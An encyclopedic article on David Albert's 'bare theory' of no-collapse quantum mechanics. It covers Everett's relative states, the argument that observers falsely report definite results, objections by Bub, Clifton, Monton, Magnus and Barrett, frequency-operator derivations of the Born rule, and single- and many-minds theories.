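# The bare theory: quantum mechanics without collapse, in which observers are wrong about having seen definite outcomes

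## Measurement without collapse, and what the bare theory says

The bare theory is a version of quantum mechanics in which most measurements have no result. It keeps the equation that governs how quantum states change and the textbook rule for reading a system's properties off its state. It drops the textbook rule that a measurement makes the state jump to one outcome, without replacing it. An observer who has measured an electron will typically have recorded neither of the possible results, but will still answer "yes" if someone asks whether she got one. David Albert, a philosopher of physics at Columbia University, set the theory out in his 1992 book *Quantum Mechanics and Experience* as a way of understanding a proposal the physicist Hugh Everett III published in 1957.

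### Electron spin and the two laws

Electrons have a property called spin. A physicist who measures it along some chosen direction, say the vertical, gets one of two results, "up" or "down". Write (up) for the state of an electron that is certain to give "up", and (down) for the state of one that is certain to give "down". Most electrons are in neither state. They are in a superposition, which is a weighted sum of the two, and physicists call the weights amplitudes. The example throughout will be an electron in the state

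0.6 (up) + 0.8 (down).

Amplitudes can be complex numbers, but real numbers are enough here. The probability of each result is the squared size of its amplitude (the Born rule), so a measurement gives "up" with probability 0.36 and "down" with probability 0.64.

Such an electron is also certain to give "up" along a different direction, one tilted about 106 degrees from the vertical. A batch in which 36 percent of the electrons were in the state (up) and 64 percent in the state (down) would give "up" along that direction only about 54 percent of the time. So the sum can't mean that each electron really is in one of the two states and nobody knows which. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* notes more generally that an electron with a definite spin along one of three perpendicular axes is in a superposition of up and down along the other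 two.

A state in which a quantity has one definite value is an eigenstate of that quantity. Each measurable quantity corresponds to an operator, which turns states into other states. An eigenstate is a state that the operator merely multiplies by a number, and that number is the value. So (up) is an eigenstate of vertical spin, and 0.6 (up) + 0.8 (down) is an eigenstate of tilted spin but not of vertical spin. Textbook quantum mechanics adds the eigenstate link, the rule that a system has a property if and only if its state is an eigenstate of having that property. The "only if" implies that an electron in the second state has no vertical spin at all, known or unknown.

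The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, following John von Neumann's formulation of quantum mechanics, gives two laws for how states change over time. As long as nobody measures a system, its state follows the linear dynamics, usually given by Schrödinger's equation, which is deterministic. "Linear" means that a sum evolves into the sum of what each part would have become: if A turns into A′ and B turns into B′, then 0.6 A + 0.8 B turns into 0.6 A′ + 0.8 B′. When somebody measures the system, the collapse postulate applies instead, and the state jumps at random to an eigenstate of the measured quantity, with probabilities given by the Born rule.

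### Eve's measurement

Bub, Clifton and Monton (1998), in *The Bare Theory Has No Clothes*, follow an observer called Eve who wants to know an electron's spin. In their version she reads it off a recording device; treating the device as part of Eve makes no difference to the argument. Suppose that Eve is competent, at least in the easy cases. If the electron is in the state (up), she ends up with a record of "up", and if it is in the state (down), she ends up with a record of "down". In both cases she leaves the spin as it was:

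(up, Eve ready) → (up, Eve records up)

(down, Eve ready) → (down, Eve records down)

Now hand her the electron with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8. The starting state is 0.6 (up, Eve ready) + 0.8 (down, Eve ready). Linearity leaves no choice about the rest. Each part does what it would have done alone, and the final state is

0.6 (up, Eve records up) + 0.8 (down, Eve records down).

This is an eigenstate neither of Eve's having recorded "up" nor of her having recorded "down", so by the eigenstate link she has recorded neither. Eve and the electron are now entangled, meaning that the pair has a quantum state but Eve and the electron no longer have states of their own.

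With collapse, the state instead jumps to (up, Eve records up) with probability 0.36, or to (down, Eve records down) with probability 0.64. Either way, Eve has recorded one determinate outcome, which looks much more like what happens in laboratories. The measurement problem is that the two laws give incompatible accounts of the same event, and which one applies depends on whether the event is a "measurement", a term the textbook never defines. Eve and her instruments consist of atoms, so if the linear dynamics governs atoms, it is hard to see how it could fail to govern Eve, and then no collapse ever happens.

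The conflict is about facts, and a hard enough experiment would reveal it. Everett made the point with a story, which the physicist Eugene Wigner later made famous, about an observer in a sealed room and a second observer outside it. The uncollapsed state above is an eigenstate of a quantity belonging to Eve and the electron jointly. An outsider who measures that quantity is certain to get the corresponding value if no collapse has happened, but gets it only about 54 percent of the time if Eve's measurement collapsed the state. Everett called the scenario "extremely hypothetical", since nobody could isolate a person well enough to try it, but he thought the contradiction remained despite this practical difficulty.

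Others have argued that if no feasible experiment can distinguish the superposition of a large object from an ordinary case of "one or the other, with such-and-such probabilities", perhaps no problem remains. Albert and Loewer (1989), in *Two No-Collapse Interpretations of Quantum Theory*, reply that the superposition still does not specify either outcome. They add that whatever outsiders can or can't measure, the observer will know what she believes, and she will certainly believe something definite. The bare theory is what remains if one rejects this second claim.

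### Everett's proposal

In his Princeton doctoral thesis, Everett proposed solving this problem by deleting the collapse postulate and letting the linear dynamics describe everything, including observers. He modelled observers as machines with memories and hoped to recover the rule about random jumps as "subjective appearances" to those machines. He immediately saw what was odd about a state like Eve's: "It seems as if nothing can ever be settled by such a measurement".

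Everett's answer was the relative state. Eve has no state of her own, but for any state we pick for the electron, there is a corresponding state of Eve. Relative to the electron being up, Eve has recorded "up", and relative to it being down, she has recorded "down". Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, works through what happens when such a machine measures the same particle twice. For Eve the state becomes 0.6 (up, Eve records up, up) + 0.8 (down, Eve records down, down). The two records agree in each part of the sum. Each part contains the memory that collapse would have left, and Everett concluded that to the observer described by any one part, it would look as if the state had jumped.

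Having a relative record doesn't mean that Eve has a definite record. A relative record is a record given some state of the electron, and the electron isn't in that state. The mathematics also doesn't single out (up) and (down) as the states to start from. Relative to the electron's being up along the tilted direction, Eve is in a superposition of the two records, with amplitudes of roughly 0.49 and 0.87. This relative state is as good as the other two, and it contains no definite record.

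In a footnote to the long version of his thesis, Everett allows talk of several observers, one for each part of the sum, but also insists that a single physical system is involved, so that "it is the same observer". *Everett's Relative-State Formulation of Quantum Mechanics*, an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, identifies a gap here. Everett set out to explain why observers get the records that the collapse theory predicts, but ended up describing an observer who apparently has no particular record. The encyclopedia's newer entry argues that Everett asked only that one be able to find our experience somewhere in the model, as a relative record, which is much less than most people demand of a physical theory. On either reading, he left room for others to interpret Eve's state.

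### The claims of the bare theory

The bare theory fills that room with as little as possible. It consists of these claims:

- The quantum state of a system is a complete description of it.
- The state always changes by the linear dynamics, during measurements as at any other time, and observers are physical systems like the rest.
- A system has a property if and only if its state is an eigenstate of having it.
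- There is no collapse, and there are no extra worlds, minds or particle positions to make up for its absence.

*Quantum Reality, Perspectivalism and Covariance* (2019) makes a point that helps explain why the result is so strange. Suppose that Eve has a determinate result. By the eigenstate link, the state must then be an eigenstate of that result. A moment earlier it was a superposition, so a collapse must have happened. The eigenstate link, an unbroken linear law and determinate results therefore cannot all hold. The bare theory gives up determinate results. The textbook theory instead breaks the linear law, while many-worlds theories give up the link, as does David Bohm's theory, which adds particles that always have definite positions.

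The bare theory is easily confused with many worlds, since both take Eve's final state exactly as the linear dynamics delivers it. In the version of many worlds that the physicist Bryce DeWitt made popular from 1970 on, each part of the sum describes a world. After the measurement there are two Eves, one with a record of "up" and one with a record of "down", and both records are ordinary. Saunders, who favours many worlds, compares this to the electromagnetic field, which carries many radio programmes at once. That seems mysterious only if one insists that there is a single programme in a superposition. The bare theory makes the equivalent claim about Eve, that there is one Eve in a superposition of records, with no fact about which result she has. She does not have both results, or one that she has forgotten and someone else could look up.

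The observer is still disposed to say that everything went normally. Because the dynamics are linear, she will answer "yes" when someone asks whether she got a definite result, but by the eigenstate link her answer is false.

### Where the theory came from

The newer Stanford entry credits the physicist Robert Geroch with a similar reading of Everett in 1984. *Against Many-Worlds Interpretations* (Kent 1990) summarizes it unsympathetically. Geroch's central notion was "preclusion". Roughly, the theory precludes a region of the space of possible arrangements of things if the wave function (the quantum state, spread over that space) becomes very small there. Geroch claimed that one can restate every prediction of quantum mechanics as the claim that some region is precluded. Kent objected that "this result will occur with probability one half" cannot be restated this way, and that preclusion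 does not explain how anyone perceives a definite result. Geroch's reading presumably resembles the bare theory in adding nothing to the wave function, but Kent's summary of it includes no observer who is wrong about her own records.

Albert and Barry Loewer, a philosopher now at Rutgers, introduced that observer in a 1988 article on how to interpret many worlds. They did not intend to leave her in that condition, and proposed attaching non-physical minds to each observer. In the 1989 paper they consider an observer in a state like Eve's, note that by the usual rule she has no definite belief, and comment, "Now this cannot be right." Their argument starts from the same "yes". A person in that state will report a definite belief. If she is an authority on her own mind, the report is true, so the quantum state is an incomplete description of her and something must be added to it.

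Albert's 1992 book reverses the argument, keeping the quantum state as the complete description and giving up Eve's authority over her own mind. *The bare theory and how to fix it* locates the presentation on pages 116 to 125 and describes it as one way of understanding Everett. Magnus (2004), in *The price of insisting that quantum mechanics is complete*, presents it as a way to maintain that quantum mechanics is complete despite the measurement problem. Neither description implies that Albert believed the theory. Bub and colleagues report that he called the explanation of Eve's answer "amazingly cool", but the conclusion they quote from him is only that maybe the linear laws are the complete laws, and maybe the appearances to the contrary are delusions that those laws cause. The newer Stanford entry also lists the book as a source on the theory's problems.

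Most of the detailed work is by Jeffrey Barrett, whose Columbia dissertation, *Quantum Mechanics Without the Collapse Postulate* (Barrett 1992), already refers to "Albert's bare theory and its suggestive properties". These properties are what the linear dynamics makes good observers report, such as that they got a definite result. In *The suggestive properties of quantum mechanics without the collapse postulate*, Barrett (1994) asks how much of the standard theory's power to predict and explain survives if one drops collapse and adds nothing. He concludes that the properties are not enough to make the theory acceptable, though someone might use them to build a better one. The dissertation had also planned to use them this way, while avoiding the bare theory's empirical problems.

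It is doubtful that Everett held the bare theory. The bare reading assumes that he dropped collapse and kept the eigenstate link, but *Four Tails Problems for Dynamical Collapse Theories* (2015) states that he did not keep the link. (David Wallace, in *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2007), rejects the link himself and lists the bare theory under "how not to think about the wave function".) There is some evidence for the bare reading. In 1957 DeWitt complained in a letter, "I simply do not branch", and Everett replied that on his theory no observer would be aware of branching. Barrett (1995), in *The Single-Mind and Many-Minds Versions of Quantum Mechanics*, thinks that the bare theory's suggestive properties particularly interested Everett. Everett may have accepted the link for the state of the whole, where Eve has no record, and then looked for her experience in the relative states.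 But the bare theory does not use relative states, which were his main device. It is hard to accept as an account of his view, and more useful as a test of how much he was entitled to claim once he had given up collapse.

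## Why an observer would report a definite result

After her measurement, Eve and the electron are in the state 0.6 U + 0.8 D, where U is (up, Eve records up) and D is (down, Eve records down). Bub and colleagues give Eve a partner, Adam, who wants to find out whether she has a definite belief about the spin, counting her record as her belief. Asking which result she got won't help him. She would answer "up" in U and "down" in D, so by linearity she goes into a superposition of the two answers, which is as hard to interpret as her superposed belief.

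Albert's idea was that Adam should ask only whether she got one of the two results, and tell her not to reveal which.

### The derivation

Assume that Eve reports honestly and correctly on her own beliefs, at least when she has definite ones. If she has recorded "up", she answers "yes", and if she has recorded "down", she also answers "yes":

(U, Eve hears the question) → (U, Eve says "yes")

(D, Eve hears the question) → (D, Eve says "yes")

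When Adam actually asks, the state is 0.6 (U, Eve hears the question) + 0.8 (D, Eve hears the question). By linearity it becomes

0.6 (U, Eve says "yes") + 0.8 (D, Eve says "yes").

Both parts contain the same answer, so it comes out of the sum like a common factor in algebra:

(0.6 U + 0.8 D) (Eve says "yes").

This is an eigenstate of Eve's saying "yes", so by the eigenstate link she definitely says it. The first bracket still contains her state from before the question, in which she has recorded neither result. Her answer is therefore "simply false", as Barrett concludes from his version of the derivation.

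The two "yes" states can differ physically. Eve might whisper in one and shout in the other. Bub and colleagues point out that only the content of the answer matters, because any sum of "yes" states is also a "yes" state. Eve can also put the question to herself, without Adam, and will reach the same conclusion. She still says "yes" when Albert's question specifies that the belief be "not uncertain and not confused and not vague and not superposed".

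*On the quantum measurement problem* (2015) discusses what would happen if the observer in Wigner's sealed room sent out a message saying whether she had seen a definite outcome, but not which one. Such a message contains no information about the outcome, so it should not collapse the state that the outsider assigns to the room. One possibility in the paper is that she would perceive a "blurred reality" and report no definite outcome. An observer with Eve's dispositions would instead report "yes", and the state 0.6 U + 0.8 D would remain intact. After receiving her "yes", the outsider could still perform the joint measurement that shows that no collapse took place.

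### How little "yes" conveys

Physically, Adam's question is a measurement of whether Eve's state lies in the space spanned by U and D, the set of all weighted sums of the two. Every state in that space produces the answer "yes". An Eve who has not yet measured the electron is outside the space and can truthfully answer "no". Her answer therefore shows whether she has measured the electron, but not whether she ended up with a definite record. Bub and colleagues note that Albert knew this. His point was that Eve gives the same answer in the superposition as in U or D, so she and everyone around her get the same impression in all three cases.

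Eve's answer can also be read as true. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* explains that, under the eigenstate link, a system can definitely have the property "p or q" without definitely having p or definitely having q. The same applies to Eve and the property "recorded up or recorded down". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore describes the bare theory as predicting "disjunctive outcomes", in which Eve determinately gets "up or down" without determinately getting either one. Magnus notes that her report is false only if "or" has its ordinary meaning, on which one of the two alternatives must hold. Eve presumably means it that way. Bub and colleagues observe that if Adam asked her whether her beliefs obey the classical "or", she would also say "yes".

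### Measuring twice, and comparing notes

If Eve doubts her result, she can measure the electron again. Provided nothing has disturbed it, her two records match in each part of the sum, as with Everett's machine observer. Asked whether she got the same result both times, she says "yes", by the same argument as before. Or Adam can measure the electron himself, which gives

0.6 (up, Eve records up, Adam records up) + 0.8 (down, Eve records down, Adam records down).

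When they compare notes, both will report that their results agree. Barrett calls these two facts repeatability and agreement, and lists them as suggestive properties along with the determinate-result property derived above. His list also includes frequencies and randomness, which need long series of measurements. On the ordinary reading, the new reports are false too, since there were no particular results to agree.

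An observer would usually confirm a result by repeating the measurement or asking a colleague to check it. On the bare theory, both checks succeed even when there is no definite result, so passing them can't show that collapse happened. Barrett adds that the derivations hold in any theory that keeps the linear dynamics and in which an observer in an eigenstate of making a report makes that report. Theories that add definite records to the quantum state therefore predict the same reports, which can then be true.

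### The calibration objection

The derivation assumes that Eve is right about herself in U and D, and it implies that she is wrong in every superposition of the two. But someone who can judge whether her own belief is definite should say "yes" when it is and "no" when it isn't. If Eve can't do this, Albert may have chosen a bad model of her.

Bub and colleagues show that there is no better one. Their "Bare Theorem" states that three conditions cannot all hold:

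- Some process that obeys the linear dynamics takes Eve from the question to her answer.
- She answers "yes" if she has a definite belief by the eigenstate link, and "no" if she doesn't.
- Adam, or Eve herself, can tell her "yes" from her "no".

The proof uses the overlap between two quantum states, a number whose size is 1 if the states are the same and 0 if some measurement could distinguish them with certainty. The overlap of U with 0.6 U + 0.8 D is 0.6. Evolution under Schrödinger's equation preserves overlaps, so the overlap must still be 0.6 after Eve has answered. But if she said "yes" in one case and "no" in the other, and Adam could reliably tell the answers apart, the overlap would be 0.

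People do answer questions about their own beliefs, by some physical process or other, and a listener can tell "yes" from "no". So Eve's competence has to give way somewhere. Albert keeps her "yes" answers correct and sacrifices the "no" answers. Bub and colleagues point out that one could just as well do the opposite. Take the equal sum and the equal difference of the two belief states, as Magnus does:

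S = (U + D)/√2

T = (U − D)/√2

Eve has no definite belief in S or T, so suppose she correctly answers "no" in both. By linearity, she must then also answer "no" in U = (S + T)/√2, where she has recorded "up", and in D = (S − T)/√2. This Eve is deluded in the other direction, since she denies having a definite belief even when she has one. Counted over all the combinations of U and D, she is still right more often than Albert's Eve, whose "yes" is correct only in U and D themselves.

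A defender of the bare theory can answer that real people aren't like this. Nobody who has clearly seen "up" goes on to deny having seen anything definite, so human brains evidently have the "yes" wiring. Bub and colleagues accept that an interpretation of quantum mechanics need not work out from first principles how a brain responds to a question, as long as it can represent the response. Magnus attributes a similar view to Barrett, that the theory need only show our experience to be physically possible. Magnus also reports the suggestion that "no" wiring would require brains to make delicate interference measurements, which seems biologically unlikely. This suggestion is weak, because "no" wiring doesn't require such measurements. An Eve who says "no" in S and T says "no" throughout the space, and she can do that simply by saying "no" if she has recorded "up" and "no" if she has recorded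 "down".

Bub and colleagues reply that the bare theory was supposed to be attractive because it treats all measurable quantities alike. Some rival theories have a preferred observable, a quantity that always has a definite value whatever the quantum state, and purists dislike this favouritism. But a bare theorist who chooses the "yes" wiring because it is right in U and D, and ignores how it does in S and T, also favours one pair of states. This choice is just as objectionable as the rivals' choice of a preferred observable.

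This seems only half right. As physical processes, the two wirings don't favour any pair of states. Each gives the same answer for every state in the space, and they differ only in which word they output. The difficulty is about what "yes" means, because U and D become special when someone interprets "yes" as a report of definiteness and looks for the cases in which the report is correct.

### Can "yes" mean "my result was definite"?

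Magnus argues that if Eve is only a quantum system, no state of her brain can be the judgement that her result was definite. A brain state counts as that judgement at least partly because of when she would assent and when she would withdraw her assent. She would have to say "yes" to definite results and "no" to superposed ones, and linearity rules out doing both. Yet the bare theory's explanation of why the world looks normal to her depends on her having exactly this belief. Magnus concludes that the theory is inconsistent, not merely strange.

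*The Quantum Measurement Problem* supplies a technical fact that supports him. Yes/no measurements correspond to projection operators, each of which picks out a space of states, such as all the sums of U and D. No projection operator picks out all and only the eigenstates of a quantity like Eve's record. Whether her state is one of those eigenstates has a true or false answer, but no standard yes/no measurement can reveal it. Weinstein (1995), in *Undermind*, had already criticised Albert and Loewer's argument for many minds, arguing that it wrongly matches projection operators to yes/no questions. Skokowski (2021), in *Observing a Superposition*, followed the observer's belief states through the measurement and argued that she does not end up with the beliefs claimed for her.

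The charge of outright inconsistency depends on how reliable people must be before their words have a meaning. A dreamer may insist that she is awake and be unable to notice otherwise, but "I am awake" still means what it usually means. A bare theorist could likewise say that Eve's "yes" gets its meaning from U and D, and that she misapplies it in superpositions of the two. Still, a milder version of Magnus's point is hard to dismiss. Eve's answer depends only on whether she has measured, since she says "no" before and "yes" afterwards. This pattern fits "I have carried out the measurement" better than "my result was definite". If she means that she has carried out the measurement, she is telling the truth, and the theory can no longer rely on her being under an illusion.

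### Seeing "up"

Bub and colleagues' main objection is that the bare theory fails even if Eve's "yes" means what Albert wants it to mean. People who measure an electron believe they saw "up" or believe they saw "down", not merely that they saw something definite.

They distinguish an inner Eve, who holds beliefs about the electron, from an outer Eve, who reflects on those beliefs. When outer Eve considers whether inner Eve has one of the two beliefs, she concludes "yes". When she considers which, she goes into a superposition of concluding "up" and concluding "down". By the eigenstate link, she then neither takes herself to believe "up" nor takes herself to believe "down". Whether she says any of this aloud makes no difference. Michael Dickson, a philosopher of physics, gave a blunter version of the argument in 1998. Magnus reports him as arguing that the theory is obviously false because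 it implies that you would give no determinate answer if someone asked you whether the electron was up or down.

Eve's beliefs are consistent, though they don't resemble ordinary experience. She fails to believe that she saw "up", which is different from believing that she didn't. Bub and colleagues compare her to a formal system that can prove "G or not G" for some sentence G but can prove neither G nor its negation. Eve also can't start from her belief that she saw one of the two results and work out which it was. Concluding "up" is another physical state of hers, and she can be determinately in it only if she was in U to begin with. Adding an Eve who checks whether the outer and inner Eves agree doesn't help either, because they will agree without there being any fact about what they agree on.

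Barrett, in correspondence with Bub and colleagues, suggested a way to give Eve's belief more content. Let her measure three electrons, the first in the state (up), the second in the state (down) and the third in the superposition. She has ordinary, definite records of the first two. Her final state is

0.6 (Eve records up, down, up) + 0.8 (Eve records up, down, down).

In each part, the third record matches exactly one of the earlier two. So if Adam asks whether the third experience was like one of the first two, she will definitely say "yes". This is an improvement, since she now compares her supposed result with experiences that she really had. But if he asks whether it was like the first one, she goes into a superposition of "yes", with amplitude 0.6, and "no", with amplitude 0.8, so she still has no definite belief about which of the two it was like.

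The gap is easier to see in a longer series. Suppose Eve measures a hundred electrons, all in the state 0.6 (up) + 0.8 (down). The sequence with the largest amplitude is a hundred "down" results, and its amplitude is only 0.8 to the hundredth power, about two ten-billionths. Her state is therefore extremely close to one in which she answers "yes" to "did you ever see up?" Bub and colleagues reply that people also believe things about particular trials, such as that number 13 came out "up", and Eve has no such belief. Barrett noticed that, for any particular sequence, Eve approaches a state of denying that it was hers as the series grows, although she still reports that she got some particular sequence. These reports can't all be true in ordinary logic.

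A defender of the bare theory might deny that anyone has specific beliefs of this kind, since theories are allowed to explain appearances away. Barrett makes this point, and Magnus illustrates it with a child who is afraid of a vampire outside her window. We only have to explain why she believes in the vampire. Philosophers of mind do the same on a larger scale. Daniel Dennett tries to explain away many of the features that people ascribe to consciousness, and Paul Churchland tries to explain away the idea that beliefs have the structure of sentences. Magnus finds no formal boundary between what a theory must explain and what it may explain away, so he does not think that oddity alone can refute the bare theory.

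The vampire example helps the bare theory less than it might seem to. The child believes that there is a vampire, and the explanation accounts for that belief. Similarly, if Eve's "yes" means what it should, she believes that she got some result, and the theory accounts for that belief. But it can't account in this way for a belief that she saw "up", because it implies that she neither saw "up" nor believes that she did.

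A determined bare theorist can accept this and point to what Eve would say about it. If asked whether she knows which result she got, whether she could name it, or whether it is vividly before her mind, she will answer "yes" each time, because she would do so in both U and D. She will give the normal reply to every question that avoids naming the result. A reader who has just seen a detector show "up" will feel that this fact refutes the theory, but Eve would also say that she has a refutation of that kind. *On the nature of experience in the bare theory* (1997), written in response to objections to the theory, accordingly distinguishes a sense in which the theory can account for our experience from a sense in which it can't.

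## Frequencies, probability and self-location

Physicists mostly test quantum mechanics by repeating a measurement many times and counting the results. If Eve measures a long series of electrons, all in the state 0.6 (up) + 0.8 (down), by the Born rule about 36 percent should come out "up", in no predictable order. On the bare theory she has no particular results to count, but the linear dynamics still determines what she would report. According to Barrett, as the series grows without end, Eve's state approaches one in which she answers "yes" if Adam asks whether her results had the usual quantum frequencies, and also "yes" if he asks whether they were randomly distributed. Barrett calls these the relative-frequency and randomness properties.

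Eve's report that she got a determinate result is exact after a single measurement, but her reports about statistics become exact only in the limit of infinitely many measurements, which no experiment reaches.

### The frequency operator

The mathematics comes from attempts to derive the Born rule, by David Finkelstein in 1963, James Hartle in 1968 and Neill Graham in 1973. After N measurements, Eve's state is a sum with one part for every possible sequence of N records. The frequency operator F multiplies each part by its fraction of "ups", so it multiplies a part with the records up, down, down, up, down by 0.4. A state with one definite sequence is therefore an eigenstate of F, and its value is the frequency. In 2005, Caves and Schack, in *Properties of the frequency operator do not imply the quantum probability postulate*, wrote the operator as an average:

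F = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / N

Each P keeps the parts of the state in which one particular electron is up and removes the rest.

Eve's whole state, call it Ψ, contains sequences with every fraction from 0 to 1, so it is not an eigenstate of F. To see how far off it is, compare FΨ with qΨ, where q is any number we like. If the two were equal, Ψ would be an eigenstate with frequency q. The squared distance between them is

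(q − 0.36)² + (0.36 × 0.64)/N.

This is Pythagoras's theorem in many dimensions. Different sequences correspond to perpendicular directions, so we multiply the squared gap between each sequence's fraction and q by the sequence's squared amplitude, then add up the results. The sum has the same form as the variance of a run of coin tosses, but so far we have not assumed that squared amplitudes are probabilities.

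The first term vanishes only if q is 0.36. The method was attractive because it gets this Born-rule number from the geometry of quantum states. With q = 0.36, the remaining squared distance is 0.2304/N, which is 0.0023 for a hundred electrons and 0.00000023 for a million, but never zero.

### Why "almost" is not enough

The eigenstate link requires an exact eigenstate, so a state very close to one doesn't qualify. Suppose Eve answers "yes" if between 31 and 41 percent of her results were "up", and "no" otherwise. After 100 measurements, the parts of her state in which she says "no" have a total squared amplitude of about a quarter. After 10,000, it is less than one part in 10²⁰. In both cases she is in a superposition of the two answers, so by the eigenstate link she gives neither. For any real laboratory, then, the bare theory doesn't even predict that the observer will falsely report that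 the frequencies were right. Bub and colleagues note that Albert himself thought the story too idealized for this reason.

In textbook quantum mechanics we may ignore a remainder of one part in 10²⁰, because a squared amplitude is a probability and one that small practically never matters. The bare theory has no rule connecting squared amplitudes to probabilities, so calling the remainder negligible because it is unlikely assumes what the frequencies were supposed to establish. *Postulates and measurements in Everett's Quantum Mechanics* (2016) argues that it is circular in this way to use the Born rule to interpret Finkelstein's and Graham's arguments, which rely on the distribution of frequencies becoming narrower as N grows.

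Closeness might count for something by itself, without probabilities, but how close Eve's state is depends on how one measures closeness. As the series grows, the distance in the formula shrinks, yet Eve's state becomes perpendicular to every state with one exact frequency, an observation by Euan Squires that Caves and Schack cite. For example, the sequences with exactly 36 percent "up" have a total squared amplitude of about 0.08 when N is 100, and about 0.008 when N is 10,000.

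Hartle avoided the remainder by considering an infinite series from the start. He argued that its state is an exact eigenstate of an infinite frequency operator, with the Born-rule probability as its eigenvalue. Caves and Schack object that the finite operators don't determine the infinite one. One can also build it from the fourth powers of the amplitudes without contradicting what the finite operators imply about definite sequences. Eve's infinite series would then have a frequency of 0.1296/(0.1296 + 0.4096), or about 24 percent. Choosing the operator that gives 36 percent tacitly assumes the Born rule.

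They also object that, even if Hartle chose the right operator, a limiting frequency doesn't depend on any finite number of results. Eve could record "down" a billion times in a row and still have a series whose frequency of "up" tends to 36 percent, so the limit implies nothing about a series that ends. Caves and Schack also report unpublished work by Coleman and Lesniewski, who defined an observable for whether an infinite sequence is random in a strict mathematical sense. The infinite series of electrons is in an exact eigenstate of being random, unless each electron was already certain to give one of the results, but this too implies nothing about any finite stretch.

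Zhang (2026), in *Summing to Uncertainty*, finds another fault in how Hartle's argument handles mixed states, which describe, for example, a source that emits electrons in one of several states with given probabilities. Two calculations that both fit Hartle's idea give different answers for an infinite series of such electrons. Zhang repairs this by assuming that the frequencies for the separate states can be added, but points out that this assumption is itself probabilistic.

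Caves and Schack call the method "flawed at every step". *Macroscopic observables and the Born rule* (2008) is less dismissive and proposes a different definition of the infinite operator that meets some of the objections. Under this definition, however, the Born rule implies nothing about individual experiments. A bare theorist could accept that, since the bare theory has no individual results, but would still need experiments that never end.

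### A frequency is not a sequence

Even if we grant Eve an exact frequency, she has no list of results from which she could have worked it out. About 2 × 10²⁷ different sequences of a hundred results contain exactly 36 "ups", and being in an eigenstate of the frequency doesn't put her in an eigenstate of having recorded any one of them.

The philosopher Howard Stein raised this problem in 1984 in a reply to Geroch's reading of Everett, which Bub and colleagues treat as essentially the bare theory. Stein said that physicists check frequencies by "performing the experiments and noting and counting their outcomes". He thought Geroch's physicists would instead need "obliviating apparatus", which records whether the predicted frequency occurred and destroys all the details. He compared the idea to the Academy of Lagado, the institute of absurd research in *Gulliver's Travels*.

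Bub and colleagues accept the starting point but think Stein goes too far. No machine that erases results is needed. Under the eigenstate link, a system registers a piece of information only if it is in an eigenstate of registering that information. In the idealized limit, an ordinary observer with an ordinary notebook meets this condition for the frequency but not for the individual entries. The individual entries are missing because of how the theory assigns properties, whatever the apparatus.

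The corrected objection seems worse for the bare theory than Stein's version, which an experimenter could avoid by not using strange apparatus. Even if Eve carefully writes down each result and counts them at the end, she will have a total but no definite individual entries.

### Giving Eve a mind, or many

Theories that add definite records can make better use of the same reports. Albert and Loewer's single-mind theory, for example, gives every observer a nonphysical mind that always has definite beliefs. Eve's brain still follows the linear dynamics into the superposition 0.6 U + 0.8 D. Her mind moves at random to one part, with probability 0.36 of coming to believe "up" and 0.64 of coming to believe "down". It then evolves with that part, so it remembers what it saw.

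Their complaint about this theory was that the brain doesn't fix the mind. Eve's physical state is the same whether she believes "up" or "down", a kind of non-physicalism that they called "especially pernicious", as Barrett reports. They therefore proposed the many-minds theory, in which each observer has an infinity of minds. Each one still moves at random, but 36 percent of Eve's minds come to believe "up" and 64 percent come to believe "down", and her physical state does fix these proportions. (Barrett adds a small correction: since the minds move independently, this holds with probability one, but not strictly always.)

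Albert and Loewer accept that these minds' beliefs about the world are almost always mistaken, because neither the electron's spin nor the pointer's position is definite. This reverses the bare theory's illusion, since each mind is right about which belief it has but wrong about the pointer. The benefit is that physics stays deterministic and local, and probabilities apply to something definite, namely what an individual mind will experience next.

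Barrett doubts that the benefits of positing infinitely many minds justify doing so. Eve's brain determines how her minds divide up, but she can't observe that division. The one mind she knows depends on her brain no more closely than it does in the single-mind theory. "What comfort is it supposed to give me", he asks, that the whole collection depends on the physical state?

In either theory, the probability rule for minds looks like something invented to fit the data. Barrett argues in the same 1995 paper that there was little choice about it. His argument for the many-minds theory assumes three things about a mind whose observer measures an endless series of identically prepared electrons:

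- With probability one, its beliefs match the statistical reports that the observer makes in the limit.
- The same law governs every trial.
- Every finite sequence of results is possible.

Let p be the probability that the mind records "up" in a given trial. If p is the same in every trial, regardless of earlier results, then by the law of large numbers the mind's frequency of "up" tends to p with probability one. In the limit, the observer reports a frequency of 0.36. For the mind's frequency to match this report, p must be 0.36, and the same reasoning works for any other pair of amplitudes.

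The other assumptions exclude laws that would give the right frequency in the wrong way. The second excludes a law under which a mind records "up" with probability 0.30 on odd trials and 0.42 on even ones, which would still give 36 percent overall. The third excludes a law under which a mind reads its results off one fixed list with 36 percent "ups". Barrett's similar argument for a single mind also uses repeatability and agreement. Eve's belief that her two results matched is true only if her mind gets "up" again after getting it once, and her belief about Adam's result is true only if his mind gets "up" as well.

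Not every report can be true, though. In the single-mind theory, Eve's mind does experience some sequence, so one of her denials that a particular sequence was hers must be false. Barrett therefore requires only her reports about the statistics to be true. His argument also assumes that minds move at random and that outcomes of probability zero can be ignored. It can show how large the probabilities must be, given that there are some, but it can't derive them from the linear dynamics alone. Albert and Loewer don't need it to, because they postulate the random motion.

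### Not knowing which branch one is in

Many-worlds theorists usually don't want random minds. Some look for probability in an observer's ignorance of which branch she is in. Gao (2026), in *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Exist in a Branching Universe?*, traces the idea to a 1998 proposal by the physicist Lev Vaidman. For a while after the world divides into two branches, neither of the two Eves has looked at the result. Each could know the quantum state of the whole universe and still not know whether she is in the "up" branch or the "down" branch. In a thought experiment of Vaidman's, a sleeping pill keeps the observer from seeing her record for some time after the measurement, so she wakes up with this uncertainty.

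Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll argued in 2018 that a rational Eve should then be 36 percent confident that she is in the "up" branch. They rely on a principle that, roughly, changes elsewhere in the universe shouldn't affect such judgements. It leads to equal confidence in branches of equal amplitude. Suppose Eve's surroundings divide the "up" branch into 9 finer branches and the "down" branch into 16, each with amplitude 0.2. The squared amplitudes still total 0.36 for "up" (9 × 0.04) and 0.64 for "down" (16 × 0.04). She should be equally confident in each of the 25 finer branches, and 9 of them, or 36 percent, are "up" branches.

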